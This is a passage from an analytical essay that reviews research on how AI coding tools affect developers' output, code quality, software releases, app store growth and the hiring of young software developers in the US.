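In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, they made about 15% more commits. The researchers found no reliable gain after that, but the code stayed worse on two measures. Warnings from an automatic checker for likely faults rose by 30%. A score for how hard the code is to follow, which increases with features such as conditions nested inside other conditions, rose by 42%.

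Much of this increase came from having more code, which produces more warnings. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but the code was still about 9% more complex. They also estimated that complexity slows later work, but that it would have to roughly triple, or warnings increase about fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor, far more than the increases they found.

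They therefore think many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less. In months when somebody was still editing the settings file, the gain in speed remained. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because a project is likely to be busier anyway in months when someone adjusts its tools.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) later applied the same method to projects that began receiving pull requests from autonomous agents such as Codex and Devin. It separated projects that already showed signs of an AI code editor from those where the agent was the first visible AI tool. The table gives the average change after adoption in both studies. An asterisk marks changes that are not statistically significant.

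| Projects | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +3%* | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Adopted an agent as their first AI tool | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Adopted an agent after an AI editor | +3%* | −6%* | +19%* | +43% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents add little speed in projects that already use an AI editor, while code complexity rises with or without one. The evidence on projects with an editor is thin, covering 117 projects and 73 for comparison. The 117 projects were also larger and more popular, and their maintainers may take longer to review agents' submissions. Their code was already becoming more complex than that of the comparison projects two months before they first used an agent, so agents can't explain all of the increase.

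Like contributors to these projects, Microsoft's engineers had used AI in their editors for years, yet they still gained 24%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer two reasons why this gain lasted when the one He and colleagues measured did not. First, the agents of 2026 were better than Cursor was in 2024 and 2025. Second, a project's average falls as less enthusiastic contributors start using the tool, whereas Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed the same engineers throughout. Volunteers can also drop a frustrating tool more easily than employees whose managers and colleagues use it. And a settings file shows only that somebody on a project tried Cursor, while Microsoft had logs of use.

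Agents' code has not needed more repairs so far, though more complex code should eventually take more work to maintain. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracks 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days after merging. Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as those written by people, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The rates for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor did not differ from the human rate. Relative to the size of the change, code from Claude Code received the least later work of any group, including people. However, code may also receive little later work because nobody uses it or dares to touch it, and 90 days is short for software that a company may keep for ten years.

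### Unfamiliar languages and unfamiliar projects

Agents might also change what a developer can work on. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Alexander Quispe and Kevin Xu tested this with 5,346 developers on GitHub. Xu works for GitHub, and Quispe did the research while at Microsoft and GitHub. They dated each person's adoption of Claude Code from the first commit that named it as co-author, and compared early adopters with later ones.

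Before adoption, the early group worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month. The average rose by 2.5 in the month of adoption, and two months later it was 0.7 higher than it would otherwise have been. The group also started using an average of 1.2 languages that they had not used earlier in the period studied, about four times the usual number. A placebo test that set the adoption dates a year too early found no effect.

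Quispe and Xu also checked whether the rise in languages came only from the agent's own work. When they excluded every commit that named Claude as co-author, about two-thirds of the rise remained. Developers can remove the co-author line, though, so an agent may have helped with some of the remaining commits.

The increase in new languages was greatest among specialists. Among developers who had been very active before adoption, those who had worked in few languages started about one new language in the month of adoption, while those who had worked in many started 0.3. This is consistent with agents supplying knowledge that a developer lacks, but it could also be because specialists have more languages left to try.

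Selection could explain much of the result. A Python programmer who decides to build an app in Rust may install Claude Code because Rust is unfamiliar. The new language and the agent then appear in the same month because the decision to build the app caused both. Quispe and Xu therefore call their estimates associations. They claim only that people delivered work in the new languages by directing an agent and checking the results, not that anyone learned them. That would be enough for the discontinuity view, which holds that AI changes who can do which work.

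Checking an agent's work is harder for someone who doesn't know the project. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that developers made with agents up to August 2025. They classified the 390 developers who contributed most to their projects as core contributors and the other 1,311 as peripheral. A peripheral contributor may be an excellent programmer who is new to the project, so the comparison is more about knowledge of the project than general skill.

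| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Accepted after a developer changed the agent's code | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged after every automatic check passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Merged without any automatic check | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Projects accepted work from core and peripheral contributors almost equally often, but the core contributors checked and corrected more of it. They also used agents more for tests and documentation, while peripheral contributors used them evenly for bug fixes, new features, tests and documentation. Where automatic checks are missing, a careless merge can go unnoticed until something breaks, and a count of pull requests doesn't distinguish it from a careful one.

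### Who gains

The evidence on how experience affects programmers' use of AI tools and their gains from them seems mixed. In the company trials of autocomplete, newer and junior staff gained most, although the differences could have been due to chance. In Sarkar's study, experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code than less experienced ones did. At Microsoft, mid-level engineers gained least from command-line agents. They merged 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days, while more junior engineers and senior managers both gained more. People with 5 to 15 years at the company also gained less than newcomers and the longest-serving staff.

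Some of the disagreement comes from the measures, because the rate at which people accept an agent's code doesn't measure how much they produce. A high acceptance rate can reflect good instructions, easy tasks or low standards. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but few people would conclude that designers judge code better. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may give the agent better context, trust their own ability to judge its work, or have more clearly defined tasks. Those may be real advantages, but they don't show that experienced developers' output rose by more.

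Junior engineers and managers at Microsoft showed the largest gains, which may be partly because the gains are percentages of different starting totals. If agents added two merged pull requests a month to everyone's total, a junior engineer who went from 6 to 8 would gain 33%, a mid-level engineer who went from 12 to 14 would gain 17%, and a manager who went from 4 to 6 would gain 50%.

The difference could also plausibly be real, because junior engineers lack knowledge that an agent can supply and managers lack uninterrupted time. One senior engineer at Microsoft said that coding tasks often took 5 to 10 rounds of clarification, of 10 to 15 minutes each, but that the waiting left useful time to review other people's work or attend meetings. Mid-level engineers who already write code most of the day have less of either problem.

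The figures for the newest staff are the least certain. Murphy-Hill and colleagues left out people who had been at Microsoft for under six months, but others in their first year may still have been learning the job, in which case their output would have risen even without an agent. The estimates also cover only people who chose to use an agent. The two most junior grades had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, whereas newer staff in Microsoft's autocomplete trial were more eager to try the tool. The juniors who did try an agent may therefore have been unusually able or confident.

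Job titles may be the wrong way to measure experience with these tools. Using an agent well requires describing the task and recognizing a bad result, which depends on knowing the particular task. *Who the Agent Rewards*, an online guide, describes a June 2026 study by Anthropic that rated people's expertise separately for each session with its agent. Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, while people at intermediate level or above did so in 28% to 33%, so expertise beyond the intermediate level added little. By this measure, a senior engineer working in an unfamiliar language could be a novice, and a junior who has spent a year on one system could be an intermediate.

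This explanation would reconcile most of the findings. Autocomplete supplies common patterns that many juniors lack. A junior who has some knowledge of the system and gives an agent a small, clear task can gain as much as anyone, while a complete beginner may be unable to tell whether the agent succeeded. Among developers who can judge its work, years of experience would make only a modest difference. But nobody has randomly assigned agents to developers at different levels and measured the same outcome for all of them, so this remains a hypothesis.

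Even if juniors gain the larger percentage, they may not catch up. If a mid-level engineer merges 10 pull requests a month and a junior merges 5, gains of 21% and 30% would take them to 12.1 and 6.5. The junior's output would rise from 50% to 54% of the mid-level engineer's, but the gap between them would grow from 5 pull requests to 5.6. Somebody also has to review the junior's additional work. If each extra pull request takes a senior colleague half an hour, the records include the junior's gain but not the time spent on review.

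## How much of the extra code becomes released software

When juniors and agents open more pull requests, somebody has to review them, and users get nothing until someone merges the changes and releases a new version. Faster coding therefore speeds up only part of the job. Amdahl's law shows how much that can help overall. It takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only part of a calculation. If coding is a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

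1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 30 of them for coding. A tool that makes coding five times faster cuts those 30 hours to 6, so the project takes 76 hours and the team can do about 1.3 times as much work. If coding took no time, the project would still take 70 hours, so the team could do at most 1.43 times as much. Brooks's limit on tools that remove only accidental difficulties follows from the same formula, with coding time set to zero.

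The law assumes that the other 70 hours stay the same. They might grow, because more code takes longer to review, or shrink, because agents also write tests and documentation.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured the gain at six stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They dated each developer's adoption of a tool from the traces it left. For autocomplete, they used the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. For Claude Code, they used the developer's first change to the instruction file that the agent reads. Autonomous agents leave identifiable marks on the pull requests they open.

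To allow for people who adopt a tool just as they get busier, the researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request around the same date one year earlier and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding weeks. They went back a year because a comparison group from the same year would have included people who used AI without leaving a public trace.

They then compared each person's weekly output with that person's average over the 11 weeks before adoption, and subtracted the matched developer's change. For autonomous agents they had no suitable comparison group, so they counted the agents' own work as a percentage of what the developer had produced before. The table gives the average changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, after the first burst of experimenting.

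| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents were added, and 180% when autonomous agents were added too. With all three, the increase was only about 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

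The sums combine different groups of people, since the autocomplete figures come from 2022 and the agent figures from 2025. Most of the later group probably already used autocomplete, so it may make more sense to multiply the autocomplete gain by the agents' combined gain than to add the two. For commits, 1.36 × (1 + 1.09 + 0.34) is about 3.3, a gain of 230%. The same method gives a gain of about 33% for releases, so the drop from commits to releases is even larger than when the gains are added.

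Lines of code are the least informative measure, because agents write longer code than people do. Commit counts are harder to inflate this way. Developers could have raised the count by splitting the same work into smaller commits, but the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

The release figures also have problems, because the study counts only how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release in a given week. A release with twice as many features counts the same as any other, and a team that releases on a fixed schedule would show no gain however much more it built. Release habits vary widely between projects. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), projects that develop coding agents publish a release every 7 to 14 commits on average, while the code editor VS Code publishes one about every 421.

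The release estimates also exclude anyone who had worked on no project with a release in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. This leaves only about 12% of the agent adopters and omits people whom AI helped to publish something for the first time. The remaining developers are probably more active than the rest, and active developers gained less at every stage. Comparing their gain in releases with everybody's gain in commits may therefore exaggerate how much of the gain is lost between commits and releases.

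The researchers did not separately estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases because they could not tell whether a person's commits or an agent's had led to a release. Some of that effect is probably included in the 20% for interactive agents, since many people in that group used both.

### A model of stacked stages

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. To turn commits into a pull request, for example, someone has to decide what belongs together, check that it works and explain it. More commits are of little use if nobody has time for that work.

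How much of a gain passes from one stage to the next depends on two numbers. The first is the weight *w* of the earlier stage, meaning the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it gets one percent more input from the stage before. The other is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which says how easily extra input can make up for missing human effort. If the input grows by a factor *A* and people's effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

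(*w* × *A*^*r* + 1 − *w*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

If the elasticity is 0.25, *r* is −3, and I assume a weight of 0.5. If AI raises the input to 2.8 times its old level, as it did for commits, 2.8⁻³ is about 0.046. The bracket is then 0.523, and raising it to the power −1/3 gives an output of 1.24 times its old level. With unlimited input, the first term disappears and output reaches only 1.26 times its old level, so a 2.8-fold increase already achieves nearly all the possible gain at this stage.

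With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with *w* as the share of the work that speeds up. An elasticity of 0.25 therefore implies a tighter limit than Amdahl's.

The researchers estimated the weight and elasticity from the data on autocomplete. Because autocomplete helps only with writing code, they could treat its 228% increase in lines as the starting gain. A weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25 best reproduced the gains at the later stages. The table compares the measured gains with those the formula gives for these values. The last column shows what interactive agents would have achieved if they, too, had helped only with writing code.

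| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

The formula fits autocomplete fairly well, but that is not very surprising, since two of its numbers can be adjusted to match five others. It also assumes that every stage has the same weight and elasticity. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and don't claim to have found the true relationship between the stages.

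In the fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so either the model is wrong or the agents also help with later stages, for instance by summarizing changes for a reviewer. The researchers favor the second explanation, and the results for autonomous agents support it. These agents, which open pull requests themselves, raised the number of pull requests by 72%, while the model would predict only 20% from their code alone.

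The model holds people's effort at each later stage fixed, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing, and companies could move staff from coding to the later stages. The model's ceilings therefore apply only to teams that keep working as before, and a team that reorganizes could exceed them.

### Comparison with two tools that don't use AI

Matching adopters on past activity can't show who is about to become busier. To see how much this could distort the results, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, so that it behaves the same way on any computer.

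People who adopted GitHub Pro or Docker were much more active in the first weeks, but most of that increase disappeared within about five weeks. After 21 to 30 weeks, GitHub Pro subscribers were making 14% more commits than expected, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and Docker users were making 23% more. If Docker's whole effect came from when people adopted it rather than from higher productivity, interactive agents would still have raised commits by about 86%.

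The comparison with Docker is much less reassuring for releases. Docker adopters published 12% more releases, while autocomplete adopters published 10% more and interactive agent adopters 20% more. Subtracting Docker's effect leaves no increase for autocomplete and about 8% for interactive agents, and the margin of error for that 8% includes zero.

That subtraction is probably too large. Docker makes programs easier to publish, so some of its 12% gain should be a real effect. The Docker adopters also started in 2025, when many could have asked an agent to write the Docker file, so their gain may include some of AI's effect. But the evidence that AI increased releases is weaker than the evidence that it increased code.

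GitHub Pro and Docker can't stand in for compilers or modern code editors when comparing AI with earlier technology. The researchers chose GitHub Pro because it should have little effect on output, and Docker because its adoption leaves the same kind of trace as Claude Code's. Neither takes over the writing of code, whereas Fortran's compiler took over the translation into machine instructions. Nearly everyone in the study already had compilers and editors, so the baseline includes their effect. A similar study of Fortran's introduction might have found a very large effect.

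### Less active developers and newer models

Less active developers gained much more in percentage terms but less in absolute terms. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who had been making about 0.4 a week, which amounts to roughly one extra commit a week. The most active quarter, who had been making about 21 a week, increased theirs by 62%, or roughly 13 a week.

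Developers with little public GitHub activity may still be experienced. A senior engineer at a bank, for example, may make one public commit a month. So this pattern doesn't show that beginners gained most, though the trials of autocomplete would lead one to expect that they did.

Interactive agents brought no increase in releases among the tenth of developers who had published the most, but a 59% increase among the tenth who had published the fewest. When developers with few releases have the largest percentage gains, the average gain can be far above the growth of the total. If one developer goes from 10 releases a year to 16 and another stays at 100, the average gain is 30%, but the total rises from 110 to 116, or about 5%. The 30% in the study's headline is the average adopter's gain and does not mean that 30% more software was released.

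The gains also differed by tool. Commits by people who adopted Claude Code tripled, and their releases rose by 29%. Codex users nearly doubled the commits they made themselves, but their releases did not increase. Since developers chose their own tools, the difference could come from the users as much as from the tools.

Gains from agents grew when better models came out. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in February 2025. These developers' gain in commits declined and then leveled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were current, and it rose sharply after Opus 4.5 appeared in late November. If practice had been the cause, the gain should have risen gradually. Developers who adopted Copilot in its first three weeks in 2022 used the same model for months, and their gain stayed flat during that time after an initial spike.

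This is a reason to expect larger gains from the models released in 2026, which the study doesn't cover because its adopters all started by December 2025. It is weaker evidence that gains in software releases will grow too. The gain in commits tripled from autocomplete to interactive agents, while the gain in releases only doubled, so better tools have so far widened the gap between the code people write and the software they publish.

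### More apps, but no more use

The researchers also looked at whether the additional software found users. They collected monthly data on four marketplaces through May 2026.

| Marketplace | New products per month before agents | New products per month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after years of decline) | about 60,000 |
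| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |
| SourceForge (desktop software) | no acceleration | no acceleration |

The growth began around the time agents arrived, except in browser extensions, where it started earlier. Extensions are simple programs that autocomplete may already have made easier to write.

Total use did not grow with the number of products. The total ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

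Counts from the research firm Sensor Tower are consistent with this. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, reports that the number of new App Store apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. About 560,000 more appeared in the first half of 2026, according to Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*. But App Store downloads grew by only 3% in 2025 and 2% so far in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). It attributes the surge in new apps mainly to people with little or no coding experience, which would fit the discontinuity view that AI lets more people make software.

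Demirer and colleagues give two possible reasons why use stayed flat, and the data can't distinguish between them. The additional apps may be poor, because their makers can now write the code but still have to test and improve it. Or they may be good but nobody has found them yet, since people's attention and the space in search results don't grow with the number of apps.

They reject a third possibility, that people switched to new apps that suited them better, because a larger share of apps now fail to find even a small audience. That argument isn't conclusive. Out of every 100 new Apple apps, about 21 used to reach ten ratings, and now about 14 do. If the number of new apps doubles from 100 to 200, 28 reach ten ratings instead of 21. So a few of the additional apps probably found users, although about nine in ten did not.

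Some of the benefits also don't show up in app stores, because a program that a company builds for its own staff never appears there, and usually not in a public GitHub project either. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money that saved or whether the home-made tools work well. Purchased software's share of US investment grew over the same period, so companies were not abandoning their suppliers in large numbers.

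The GitHub estimates have the same gap. Using Microsoft's internal data for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that their public records identified only 24% of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent. The estimates describe those people reasonably well, since 73% of their use was public. The other 76% worked only on private code, much of which belongs to companies, which often have stricter rules about review and release. The study also had no direct measure of quality at any stage, so a release full of faults counts as much as a good one.

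### Can agents take over the later stages?

On the continuity view, the shrinking gains are expected, because Fortran also sped up the whole job much less than it sped up coding. A 30% gain in releases is smaller than Fortran's overall gain of 1.6 to 2.3 times. In this respect, the AI tools of 2025 looked like earlier tools, even though they increased the amount of code far more.

Unlike a compiler, an agent could in principle review pull requests and publish releases. In the fitted model, less of a gain is lost before release if it enters at a later stage. Doubling the number of pull requests directly would raise releases by about 25%, almost three times as much as unlimited code would. If AI did all the work at the last stage without human review, the limit on releases would disappear. The view that AI is a break in the profession depends on agents continuing to move into later stages.

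Code review is the next obstacle. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) examined 50 documents in which companies, project maintainers and other practitioners discussed the strain that agents put on pull requests. The most common complaint was that reviewers could not keep up. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Faros AI, a company that sells analytics for software teams, compared the periods when its customers used AI least and most. When they used it most, the median pull request review time was more than five times as long, and 31% more pull requests went through without any review.

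Some of those merges may have had a review that left no record. The company Zed, for example, has built a tool in which developers review a change by talking with an agent, without opening a pull request. Treude and Baltes point out that any study based on pull requests would count such a change as unreviewed or miss it. They also found that the most common response so far is to restrict who may submit changes. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for, and the web browser project Ladybird takes code only from its own maintainers. These rules protect reviewers' time by letting in less code, so review remains the bottleneck.

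A more radical answer is to let agents do the reviewing. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that an agent's approval is sufficient for the vast majority of changes, including bug fixes and small features, and that requiring more is wasteful. *Not All Agents Are Equal* provides some support for this. It found that agents' pull requests in popular projects contained signs of security weaknesses no more often than people's did. But people had chosen the tasks and often checked the results, and Copilot's pull requests each took several human reviews. The finding is therefore weak evidence about code that no person has looked at.

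Automated review also wouldn't help much with the last stage, release, because a team has to decide whether the product is ready and whether anyone wants it, and then has to support what it publishes. In Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says some of the bottlenecks are technical or mechanical tasks that AI isn't yet good at. He expects AI to ease others, such as slow approvals, and suggests that companies use smaller teams and shift people toward merging, releasing and maintaining software.

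That advice leaves open whether a company with smaller teams would have more teams or fewer developers. If each developer produces 30% more finished software, the number of developers stays the same only if customers want 30% more software. Evidence from the app stores suggests that consumers don't want that much more, at least not yet. Companies may have much more unmet demand, but the study could not observe their internal software.

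## Payroll and hiring data since 2022

US companies employ more software developers than they did in 2022, but fewer developers under 26. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's effect on jobs to come through slower hiring, which should show up in payroll data. That effect is hard to isolate because interest rates, taxes and working habits also changed for software companies around the time ChatGPT came out.

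### A 19% shortfall among young workers

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for US employers with more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers full-time staff at companies that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings that GPT-4 gave the tasks in official job descriptions. Two Federal Reserve economists, Crane and Soto, found in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) that two leading measures of AI exposure agree on only about half of the workers in the most exposed fifth. But both measures put at least 98% of people in programming-heavy jobs in that fifth, so the disagreement matters little for developers.

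Employment at the ADP companies grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there was no sign of mass job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). With data to July 2025, the same calculation gave a shortfall of 15%.

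About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, which include home health aides and construction laborers, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If those occupations are growing for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an aging population, the gap would widen even if no company hired fewer young office workers.

Older workers in exposed jobs did well. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

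About 30% of the records lack a job title. The researchers filled in many of the gaps from the same person's records in other months. Employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% with this step and by 8% without it.

### Developers by age

Among software developers alone, the fall for the youngest is steeper. In a January 2026 presentation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% in absolute terms between late 2022 and September 2025. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* (2026), Laurie Voss's latest check on his forecast that AI would create many more developers, gives a similar figure of 19%, taken from the researchers' published chart. Every age group over 30 grew, and the number of developers aged 41 to 49 rose by 14%. The latest update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*,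 from October 2026, shows the same pattern, with large declines at 22 to 25, modest ones in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest.

The size of the youngest group changes quickly with hiring because people leave the group as they age. Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had passed 25 by June 2026, so the group's size now depends almost entirely on how many young people companies have hired since then.

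Voss estimates that people aged 22 to 25 make up only about 8% of developers, so a 19% fall in that group cuts the total by about 1.5%. Growth among older developers easily outweighed this, and he estimates that the total number of developers rose by 4.4% between October 2022 and the autumn of 2025. Voss acknowledges that age is an imperfect measure of experience, since a 35-year-old career changer can be as new to the job as a 23-year-old graduate.

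Government counts also show growth. Voss cites Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in which the number of software developers rose 10%, from 1.53 million in May 2022 to 1.69 million in May 2025. Between May 2024 and May 2025, employment in related jobs changed as follows.

| Occupation | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Data scientists | +12% |
| Systems analysts | +4.4% |
| Software developers | +2% |
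| Software testers | −6.5% |
| Web developers | −11% |
| Computer programmers | −16% |

The bureau had projected that the number of computer programmers, who write code to other people's specifications, would fall by 6% over a decade. That number was already falling before 2022, so AI may be speeding up an existing decline.

A 16% fall in one year is suspiciously large because, as Crane and Soto point out, these counts average three years of surveys. If each year counts equally, the newest survey must have found only about half as many programmers as the one it replaced. Some employers may have started calling their programmers developers. Because of the averaging, the May 2025 count of developers also still includes survey answers from well before agents arrived.

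### Slower growth than the industry explains

Crane and Soto asked how many programmers there would be if companies had kept the same mix of staff. Suppose 40 of 100 programmers work in an industry that grows by 10% in a year, and the other 60 work in one that doesn't grow. With the same mix, there would then be 104 programmers. If there are only 101, something has reduced demand for programmers in particular.

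Occupations for which programming is an important skill make up about 3.7% of US jobs. In the government's monthly household survey, employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards. After allowing for changes in each industry, the estimated slowdown was about 3 percentage points a year. The same method found no consistent slowdown in the least exposed fifth of occupations.

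Over three years, the slowdown adds up to about 500,000 fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto caution against reading this as AI eliminating 500,000 jobs. Many of the people affected would have found work in other occupations, some of which now involve programming, and the estimate does not count any jobs that higher productivity creates elsewhere. The result also depends on which occupations count as programming. When they made the group about a quarter smaller or larger, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

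The timing is ambiguous too. The gap between actual and expected employment widened markedly only in mid-2024, late enough for companies to have seen what AI could do. Yet a statistical test for abrupt changes found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto think the test did not separate the effects of the pandemic's end from those of AI's arrival.

Employers may also have cut back on hiring before AI saved them any work. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects to need fewer programmers soon may stop recruiting now. Slower job growth is therefore evidence of what managers expect as well as what the tools can do.

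### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many people joined and left their employers each year, as a share of the previous year's staff. Both rates have fallen at all ages since 2022. Among young people, departures from the jobs most exposed to AI fell at least as much as departures from the least exposed jobs, whereas more young people should have left exposed jobs than other jobs if companies were replacing them with AI. The gap in young people's employment between exposed and other jobs came from hiring.

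When companies hire little and dismiss few, newcomers suffer most, because they need someone to hire them while people who already have jobs can keep them. Graduates usually enter jobs exposed to AI at 22 or later, whereas many people in other jobs have started by then, so a general hiring slowdown could cause some of the gap even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, and among people aged 18 to 21, though that group is small and its figures are erratic.

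Basic salaries followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and the salaries of developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than those of older developers for a time. Autor and Thompson predicted roughly the opposite for beginners, with lower pay and possibly more of them employed. But average pay can rise because a company has stopped hiring its lowest-paid engineers, and salaries are slow to fall in any case. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of the pay in many technology jobs.

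### Layoffs blamed on AI

The evidence on layoffs caused by AI is thin and varies by source. In New York's mandatory notices, companies had attributed only about 0.2% of layoffs to AI by late May 2026. In public announcements during 2025, the share was about 4.5%, according to figures Voss cites. Investors may welcome hearing that AI has made staff unnecessary, as in Block's disputed case, while a company has little to gain from saying so on a government form. Neither figure reliably measures how many layoffs AI caused.

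*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that companies have cited AI more often as a reason for job cuts in 2026, but that some of them seem to have wanted cash for AI investments or to have hired too many people during the pandemic. Human resources executives say AI's effect is easier to see in merged roles and in vacancies that companies never advertise. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of companies reported that AI had changed their headcount, and as many reported gains as losses.

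Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one contrary finding, suggestive evidence from California's unemployment insurance claims that college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs have had higher layoff rates.

### What else changed in 2022

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. SIEPR cites two papers that date the decline in hiring for exposed occupations to that eight-month period. To test whether interest rates or other factors explain the decline, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for differences between them. The table gives the gap in employment growth for people aged 22 to 25. I calculated the intervals from the standard errors.

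| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and degrees | −8 | −19 to +3 |

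Adjusting for interest rates doesn't change the gap, mainly because the jobs most sensitive to rates are in fields like construction, which AI hardly affects. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software companies, many of which had relied on cheap money from investors. Better evidence against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

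**Hiring excess.** Crane and Soto found that total employment in the industries with the most programmers grew by 3.8% a year before the pandemic and 4.7% a year from February 2020 to October 2022, then shrank by 1% a year. Employment is now about where it would be if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, so the recent decline looks like a correction. That could account for much of the slump in software companies' total staff, but it doesn't explain why programmers have become a smaller share of the staff in the same industries.

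**Taxes.** Starting in 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years. A company that spent all its income on developers could therefore owe tax on a profit it hadn't made. Researchers disagree about whether this reduced research spending. Crane and Soto found nearly the same slowdown in industries with few programmers, where the rule should matter less. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, but the gap for young workers has grown since then.

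The gap also remains almost as large without computer occupations (19 points) or without technology companies (17 points). So the decline extends beyond the software industry, and a tax on software research can't fully explain it. But these tests exclude most developers, so they provide little evidence about why young developers in particular have fared worse. Companies may have cut junior developers because of both taxes and AI.

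**Offshoring.** Companies that learned to manage remote staff during the pandemic may have moved junior jobs to cheaper countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same gap in jobs that people can't do from home, which helps rule out offshoring for receptionists and bank tellers but not for developers, nearly all of whom can work from anywhere. A proper test would compare the same companies' hiring of young developers in the United States and abroad, which isn't possible with US payroll records.

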